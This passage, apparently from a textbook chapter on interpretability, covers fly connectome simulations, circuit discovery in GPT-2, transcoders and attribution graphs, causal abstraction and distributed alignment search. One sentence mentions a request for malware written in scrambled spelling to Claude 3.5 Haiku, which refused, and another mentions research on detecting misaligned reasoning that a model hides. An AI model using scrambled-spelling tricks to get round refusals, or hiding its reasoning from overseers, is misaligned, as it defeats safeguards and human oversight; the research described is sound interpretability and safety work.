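*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a wiring diagram can predict what neurons do by simulating 127,400 fly neurons with a simple rule. Each neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting value. A spike in an upstream neuron raises or lowers the voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, and the neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Suppose each synapse adds 0.3 millivolts and the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. Ignoring the leak, one spike arriving through 30 synapses adds 9 millivolts and makes the neuron fire, while one arriving through 10 synapses does not. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse, and the researchers took the rest from the connectome, neurotransmitter predictions and earlier work.

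When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis to feed, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation made MN9 fire every time. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the movement. The simulation correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can activate MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for the behaviour, and the simulation identified three of those.

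Shiu and colleagues then activated 106 cell types in living flies with light. The simulation had predicted that 11 of them would trigger extension of the proboscis, and ten did. Of the other 95, four also did. The simulation was therefore right for 101 cell types, or 95 per cent, but always predicting "no extension" would have been right for 92, or 87 per cent. A better measure of success is that the simulation identified ten of the 14 cell types that do trigger extension, with one false alarm.

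Some of the simulation's failures seem to come from what it leaves out. A cell type called Phantom inhibits a second type, which inhibits a third that drives MN9. In a living fly, activating Phantom probably releases the third type from inhibition. In the simulation, no neuron fires at rest, so activating Phantom has no inhibition to remove. Another type, Usnea, matters in real flies but not in the simulation. Blocking a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea had the same effect on the flies as silencing Usnea, which suggests that it relies on neuropeptide signals that the model omits.

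Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) assumed instead that they knew what the circuit was for. They built a network of 64 cell types from the fly's visual system, using connections from the connectome. Neurons of the same type shared their unknown properties, so the model had 734 adjustable numbers for more than 45,000 neurons. The researchers trained these numbers to make the network detect motion in videos, without fitting them to any neural recordings. The activity of the model's neurons agreed with findings from 26 earlier studies, including which cell types prefer a particular direction of motion. The approach requires a correct guess about the circuit's task, which is easier for motion-detecting circuits than for most of the brain.

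A connectome doesn't always constrain activity this well. In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar trained artificial "student" networks to copy "teacher" networks. Each student had the teacher's exact connections but had to learn the properties of its units. The students often behaved differently from their teachers in conditions outside the training, so the same wiring allowed many patterns of activity. Recording a small subset of the teacher's units removed most of this ambiguity. Shiu and colleagues studied feeding partly because their brain map cut off the neurons that run between the brain and the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. Fly maps released in 2025 include these connections.

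### The indirect-object circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues described one of the first detailed circuits in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). They used the sentence from the self-repair experiments, in which "John" appears twice, and asked how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary", the indirect object. Working back from the output, they identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry out three main steps:

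1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. Other heads carry this information to the last token and make the name movers attend less to "John".
3. The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The 26 heads in the circuit also include the backup heads, and others that make the right answer less likely. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the heads outside the circuit with their average activations, the model kept 87 per cent of its preference for "Mary" over "John". But removing certain groups of heads from both the circuit and the full model affected the two differently, so something was missing from the circuit. In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues found that scores like the 87 per cent depend heavily on how researchers remove the parts outside the circuit.

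Ordinary activation patching can't isolate one of these steps, because changing a head's output affects every part that receives it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes one part's output only where it enters another. Suppose head B computes A + C, and the model's output is A + 2B. On the clean prompt, A and C are both 1, so B is 2 and the output is 5. On the corrupted prompt, A is 0. Patching this value in everywhere lowers B to 1 and the output to 2, a loss of 3. With path patching, the researcher changes A only in the input to B. B still falls to 1, but the output keeps its direct contribution from A and falls only to 3. The route through B accounts for a loss of 2, and the direct route for 1. In a real model, the losses from separate routes may not sum to the total loss.

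Testing thousands of paths by hand takes months. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output, replacing the signal along each connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. For a task in which GPT-2 Small must name a year later than a given one, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and all 68 belonged to a circuit that researchers had found by hand.

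Redundancy is a problem here, as it is for lesions. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC can delete the first one it tests without any loss. The second then becomes essential and stays. The resulting circuit works, but it omits a connection that the intact model uses. If ACDC had tested the connections in a different order, it might have omitted the other one.

### Transcoders

An attention head or an MLP takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so a circuit of these parts is coarse. Features from sparse autoencoders are finer, but each is usually a combination of many neurons, and every neuron in an MLP applies its own nonlinear function. So the effect of one feature on a later one depends on the rest of the input.

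Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The weight of the direct connection from one feature to a later one is the inner product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second's encoder vector, so it is the same for every input. For example, if these vectors are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the weight is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

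Similar features often appear in many successive layers, which makes circuits long and repetitive. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the layer they read from and to every later one. For layer ℓ, with residual stream x^ℓ, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

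ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. As with sparse autoencoders, training balances accuracy against sparsity.

The largest of these transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. A smaller research model with 18 layers was easier to imitate. When a transcoder with 10 million features replaced all its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. All the test prompts were ones that the original model had answered correctly but without great confidence.

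### Building an attribution graph

A stand-in that fails half the time is a poor basis for explaining an answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt and trace the computation in that:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the attention weights and the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream, then hold both fixed.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's features, and add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt. The output now matches the original exactly.
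3. Calculate the effect of every active feature, input token and error term on every later feature and on the output. These effects are the edges of the graph.
4. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
5. Label the remaining features by the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

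The exact match in the second step is no evidence that the graph is right, since the error terms guarantee it. What the step provides, together with the frozen attention and scaling, is a system in which effects add up. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the source's activation and w_st is the weight of the connection, including any attention heads that carry the signal between tokens. Suppose a feature receives edges of 2 and −0.5 from two other features and 0.3 from an error term. Its input is then exactly 2 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, and the feature is active if this exceeds its threshold.

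Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. Keeping only influential nodes usually makes the graph about ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20 per cent. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers simplify it further by hand for published diagrams.

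### A capital in two steps, and a sum without carrying

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or first work out that the state is Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found both routes in the attribution graph. In the route through Texas, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Together these activate features that promote "Austin".

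The graph predicts which features should change when others are altered. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened but those that promote capitals hardly changed. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals but hardly changed the "Texas" features. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect California's capital. Some replacement features that did not represent US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer, so they may fit less naturally into this circuit.

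Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku computes 36 + 59 by a less familiar procedure than Marr's cash register, which added digits from the right and carried. Haiku follows several routes at once. One determines the last digit of the sum, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9, while others estimate that the sum is near 92. Together they give 95. Some intermediate step of this kind is unavoidable, because a feature that adds its inputs and applies a threshold can't detect "the sum is 5" directly. If it responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

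Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, which has the right tens digit but ends as 9 + 9 would. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which also has the right tens digit but ends in 1 rather than the 2 that 6 + 6 would give. The two routes seem to be separate, though the graph doesn't predict exactly which wrong answer the model will give.

### How much of the computation the graphs capture

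These examples were selected from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error terms, which nobody can interpret. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from sources other than error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. The replacement score is stricter because the share lost to error terms compounds at each step. If every node on a three-step path receives 90 per cent of its input from sources other than error terms, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is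 0.9³, or about 0.73.

| Study | Model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one example | 18-layer research model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, average of 100 prompts | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.617 | 0.902 |

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) released open software for training cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved the training by letting the transcoder use more of its active features for the middle layers, which are hardest to reproduce. The study also left out prompts whose next word was trivial to predict, so the table's rows are not a ranking. On the 8-billion-parameter model, about 38 per cent of the influence on the answer still came from error terms.

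Error terms can also dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default. For example, Haiku has features that promote "I can't answer", and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about a familiar person, we need to know why those features are inactive.

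The scores only measure how much influence passes through features, so high scores would not prove a graph right. To test whether the graphs match the original model, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected stand-in and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

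Perturbing features in individual examples tests the graph less strictly than it seems to. Researchers usually change a group of features together and check only the direction of the effect, and Ameisen and colleagues often chose the layer where the effect was largest. The procedure also holds earlier layers fixed, which guarantees that some direct effects agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

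### The right output by a different route

A transcoder can reproduce every layer's output and still do so in a different way from the model. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it reports whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

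e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1), g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same holds for g and h with c and d. The second layer computes max(0, e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly but used no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on the transcoder would show the inputs producing the answer in one step, even though the network can't produce the answer when its second-layer neuron is removed.

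The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut, just as it favoured a single "blue square" feature over separate ones for colour and shape. The penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all the vectors that a feature writes. Letting an active early feature also write to a later layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a second feature there.

A reader of the original post objected that the shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which Lange and colleagues had not shown. It is fair to ask for that test, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model reasons in steps or recalls an answer needs a correct description of the intermediate steps, even when both accounts predict the same outputs.

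It is less certain whether language models have this problem, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer did not have this imbalance. In Gemma 2, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. Both results are consistent with the theory but don't prove it.

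Going back to one transcoder per layer would not remove the risk, since Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a toy case in which an ordinary transcoder also departs from the model's mechanism. It would also make the graphs harder to read. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the average path was 3.7 steps long with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. But the property that shortens the graphs can also hide real steps. In another example, separate transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

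### Explaining attention

Because the attention weights are frozen, the original graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified B as the correct answer.

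Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. Before a head turns its scores into attention weights, the score between two tokens is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the token that is looking for information, x_k is the stream at the token it might attend to, and W is fixed by the head's weights. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, plus terms for errors and constants. Researchers can then list the pairs that contribute most.

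For "Aunt Sally", important pairs linked the second "Aunt" to features on "Sally" that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed those features from "Sally", but only in the attention calculations of a chosen 3 to 10 per cent of heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". When all other heads' attention was free to change, the experiment needed more than twice as many heads, probably because some compensated for others. In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer.

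The extension uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only close to the prompt under study. It also explains the score of one token at a time, but attention depends on how the tokens' scores compare, so researchers still have to search by hand for what kept attention off the other tokens.

### The method in late 2026

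Other groups have rebuilt the method for open models and, according to a 2025 survey on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, reproduced many of the original findings. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used it to study planning in five Qwen-3 models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". The graphs contained "accountant" features that promoted "an". Setting such features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five helped models that had failed, but multiplying random features did not. Claude 3.5 Haiku had seemed to plan a line of a rhyming couplet around its last word in the "rabbit" example, but even the largest of the five models rarely did this.

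Researchers have also applied circuit tracing to models that process or generate images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as input. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in image generators and asked people to judge the altered pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected a model's habitual colour for an object more often than changing the target feature alone. Blind judging guards against bias in interpreting the results, but the case studies came from an exploratory search through about 150 graphs.

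The computation needed for training limits how far this method can scale. Each layer's features write to that layer and all later ones, so a transcoder for a 36-layer model needs 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 decoder matrices. Draye and colleagues trained one for a billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight high-end chips. Zhuo and colleagues measured their training speed on 128 chips and say that the expense kept them from going larger.

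Two leading teams have moved away from the goal the graphs were meant to serve. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to break models down into components and describe how these interact. It now prioritises work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

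## How can one test whether a system carries out a particular algorithm?

To test whether a system carries out a particular algorithm, researchers can write down the algorithm and propose which activity in the system corresponds to each of its variables. They then change that activity and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This connects Marr's algorithmic level to the implementation level. Circuit tracing works in the opposite direction, from a network's parts towards a description of what they compute.

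### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then S + z, and that a certain group of units, L, holds S. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 6). She then runs the base input again, replacing the activity in L with that from the source run. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching combined with a prediction about the output. In the algorithm, the swap changes S to 4 + 5 = 9, so if the hypothesis is right, the network's output must change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

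An output of 12 would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis. Each source number is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so swapping any two of them gives 12. A less regular source input separates the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

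An output of 14 would also occur if L held x and y separately and a later layer added them, because swapping both numbers has the same effect as swapping their sum. To test for this, the researcher has to look for a part of L that carries x alone.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two agree under every matching intervention:

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

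Here τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under these translations does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable a separate set of units. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted output.

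Other methods fit the same scheme. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a behavioural test as a check on a model with only an input and an output. Simple activation patching checks a model with one variable between the input and the output.

The 2021 paper applied the test to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. BERT judged 88 per cent of new examples correctly, and an LSTM, an older kind of network, judged 46 per cent correctly. The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step. For each intermediate result, Geiger and colleagues tried swaps for all one million pairings of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap worked.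 For almost every step, BERT matched the algorithm on a substantial share of the examples, and the LSTM matched it on far fewer. Probes had decoded one of these intermediate results from nearly every location tested, but swaps worked at only a few locations.

### Learning where a variable is stored

A variable need not have its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that reports whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its two hidden units compute

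h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. Swapping in the source's value of p should change the answer to "true". If h₁ is the supposed home of p, the swap gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". But the weights have only rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activity back, swaps the first coordinate and restores the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

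Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts a rotation matrix R until as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect:

h′ = h_base + RᵀDR(h_source − h_base)

D keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and Rᵀ reverses the rotation.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that takes four objects as input and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In a network with 16 units per layer, DAS matched this algorithm to the first layer with an interchange accuracy of 1.00, where guessing would give 0.50. The best match that used groups of individual units scored 0.73. Another algorithm, which stores the first object and does everything else in one step, also solves the task but scored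 only 0.52. Swaps can therefore distinguish between algorithms that produce the same outputs. Each score is the best of three runs and was measured on the same data used to train the rotation.

DAS can also test whether activity that seems to represent a relation between two things just stores the two things side by side. A second search within the activity that represented "the first pair matches" could not isolate the first object, with an accuracy of about 0.51. In contrast, a version of BERT that judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", did store the words side by side. A variable for the relation fitted perfectly, but its activity also split into separate representations of the two words, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98.

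Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to networks with random weights that performed at chance. DAS failed in small networks, but interchange accuracy rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-number input. In a large enough random hidden layer, DAS could find directions that happened to produce the predicted outputs.

### The objection from arbitrary mappings

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a restriction on the mapping, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activity in every layer, that some activity in each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's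 variables.

The result requires only weak assumptions, which also explain why it holds. If the activity still identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the algorithm's output after a swap, then set the activity to a pattern that makes the network produce that output. The mapping is then doing the computation, much as an overly powerful decoder does.

Such mappings can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues studied a task in which a language model must complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John", and tested for an algorithm with one variable that records the order of the names. Neural network mappings reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. For Pythia-410M, an eight-layer mapping had almost perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.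 The accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's performance more closely. The researchers lean towards linear mappings for that reason but say they cannot justify the preference formally.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988, when he argued that, on a loose enough definition, any ordinary physical object carries out any computation, because one can always pair its successive states with the steps of a program. Philosophers usually replied that the causal relations between the object's states must also match those between the program's steps. Sutter's theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if any mapping between states and steps is allowed.

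### Restricting the mapping

Researchers can reduce the risk of false matches by allowing only linear mappings, for the same reason that they prefer linear decoders. However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also produce false matches.

Suppose a layer stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and its grammatical number as n. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1, and the model produces a plural verb only if n is above zero. Gender has no effect on the verb. A researcher could also describe the layer's activity by g and a new coordinate, u = g + n, which is −2 for "man" and 0 for "woman". Putting the woman's u into the man's sentence while leaving g at −1 gives n = u − g = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Putting the man's u into the woman's sentence gives n = −3, so the verb stays singular.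 These swaps fit the false rule that women take plural verbs, because u combines gender, which distinguishes the inputs, with the unrelated number value that controls the verb.

Pythia-1B has a feature of this kind. More worryingly, the same thing happened with a plausible algorithm. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column. If a model does the same, replacing its carry value with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found one. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions the mapping used, the model still added correctly 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Self-repair could explain why accuracy fell so little, but the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was also at right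 angles to the direction that changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned.

The dispute over subspace patching concerned a similar illusion, produced by directions that were dormant in normal use. Here the model may normally use both directions, but for different purposes, so checking that the swapped activity looks natural may not reveal the error.

### Testing whether the match generalises

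Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that almost any network implements almost any algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that every such match explains anything. An algorithm is a good explanation if it predicts behaviour in cases beyond those used to find the match. For example, if a child really compares two pairs of shapes and faces by working out "same" or "different" for each pair, the child should also cope when arrows replace the faces.

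The 2025 experiments give this reply some support. The powerful mappings failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that variables found with linear mappings help predict whether a model will correctly perform altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

Testing on new examples of the same kind is too easy, though, since the false carry variable worked on sums that the researchers had kept out of training. To make a convincing case, researchers need to test a different type of input, compare the results with those from random networks, and show that the model does worse without the activity in question.

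### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

The methods above require someone to think of the right algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without having to identify it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a network's representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if a network's own variant is always closer.

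One test of the idea used transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list first, and two counted to detect duplicates. The test included 100 variants of each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between networks that sorted and networks that counted.

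On the "Mary and John" task, earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes share one algorithm and that Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models and 0.13 between the two families, although two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected. If this holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

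The method still requires some interpretation. To make the variants, researchers must already know which parts are irrelevant, and for the language models this knowledge came from the earlier circuit studies. The method also relies on linear similarity between representations, which can be high even when two networks compute partly different things.

### The fruit fly's compass

Researchers can't copy a fly's complete neural activity from one moment to another, but in one circuit they have come close to setting the variables of an algorithm by hand. The algorithm keeps track of the direction in which the animal faces:

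new heading = old heading + turn

In 1995 William Skaggs and colleagues proposed a network that could track which way a rat is facing. Its neurons form a ring in which each position represents a direction. Neighbouring neurons excite one another and inhibition suppresses the rest, leaving a single bump of activity that can rest anywhere on the ring. Such a network is called a ring attractor. Other neurons become active when the rat turns and push the bump one way or the other. The theory gave researchers a specific structure to look for, but nobody had yet seen such a ring.

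In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held fruit flies in place on a floating ball, surrounded them with a virtual scene, and recorded from neurons that tile a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. A single bump of activity moved around the doughnut as the fly turned. In darkness, the bump still followed the fly's turns, with growing error, and stayed put when the fly stood still. The bump was therefore a memory of heading and not just a response to the scene. The recordings could not show whether the ring maintained the bump itself or received it from elsewhere.

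In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate neurons at another position on the ring. A new bump formed there, the old one disappeared, and the circuit then maintained the new one. This is the biological experiment closest to an interchange intervention on the heading variable. It supports the idea that the bumps compete and that the circuit sustains whichever one prevails, though neighbouring structures may contribute.

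Two research groups identified the neurons for the "turn" variable in the same year. One set is more active when the fly turns left and another when it turns right, and each connects to the ring with a small offset, as the theory requires. Jonathan Green and colleagues showed that stimulating these neurons shifts the bump predictably, and that without them the bump follows turns poorly in the dark. Electron microscope maps later confirmed the loops between these cells and the ring, and identified neurons that could supply the inhibition. The maps also showed many more cell types and connections than the theory requires.

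These results don't show that the fly uses its compass. To test this, Green and colleagues waited until flies were walking steadily in one direction, then artificially rotated the bump of neural activity that represents heading. The flies turned in the direction that would return the bump to its original position, so downstream circuits evidently compare the heading with a goal.

Wiring maps leave out the strengths of the connections. Marcella Noorman and colleagues showed in 2024 that a ring with as few neurons as the fly's can hold a bump of activity at any angle only if these strengths are finely tuned. Otherwise the bump drifts towards a few preferred angles. The maps therefore can't show whether the fly's circuit meets this condition or how it would stay tuned as the animal ages.

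### A language model that counts characters

In text with a fixed line width, a writer has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how long the line is. One algorithm would be:

characters left = line width − characters so far

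The system would break the line if the next word and the space before it need more characters than the line has left. With a width of 40 and 34 characters written, six remain, so "tin" fits because it needs four with its space, but "silver" does not because it needs seven.

Correct line breaks show that the model has some estimate of these lengths, but it might use a rough substitute, such as the number of words. The model's internal representations make this less likely. Gurnee and colleagues found that the activity for successive character counts traces a curve through a small number of dimensions, and that sparse features respond to limited, overlapping ranges of counts along it. They compared these features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that respond when an animal is in a particular spot. The curve keeps the representations of neighbouring counts similar while still letting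 the model tell distant counts apart.

Tracing the connections showed how the model uses the curve. Early layers compute the count by adding up token lengths. Some attention heads then "twist" the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for a slightly larger line width. Their attention changes sharply near the end of the line, and combining several heads with different offsets gives a finer estimate of the space left. Later layers represent this estimate and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions, so a single weighted sum can separate words that fit from words that don't.

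Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the representations. They also used it to design "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the model's counting. One is "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to computer code. Heads that should attend to the last line break attend to the "@@" instead, and the model becomes worse at predicting the next break. This is good evidence because the account of the heads explains a specific mistake that a rule such as "break after ten words" would not predict.

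Nobody has yet tested the whole algorithm in the way described at the start of this section. Doing so would mean swapping the count, the line width and the length of the next word between many prompts, and reporting how often the model breaks the line where the algorithm would. It is also unclear whether the curve is a better unit of explanation than the features that divide it up. A graph of separate features can make one simple operation on the curve look like many small ones.

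Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers have to look for its counting mechanism in other models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, compared four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-410M. They found that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks. A model that places them well may still count differently from Haiku.

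## Do the methods give the right answer on systems whose workings are known?

It is hard to tell whether a method gives the right answer for a brain or a trained network, because there is no known answer to compare it with. Researchers can make that comparison on a computer chip, whose workings engineers know, or on a neural network built to carry out a chosen algorithm.

### A video-game chip as a test animal

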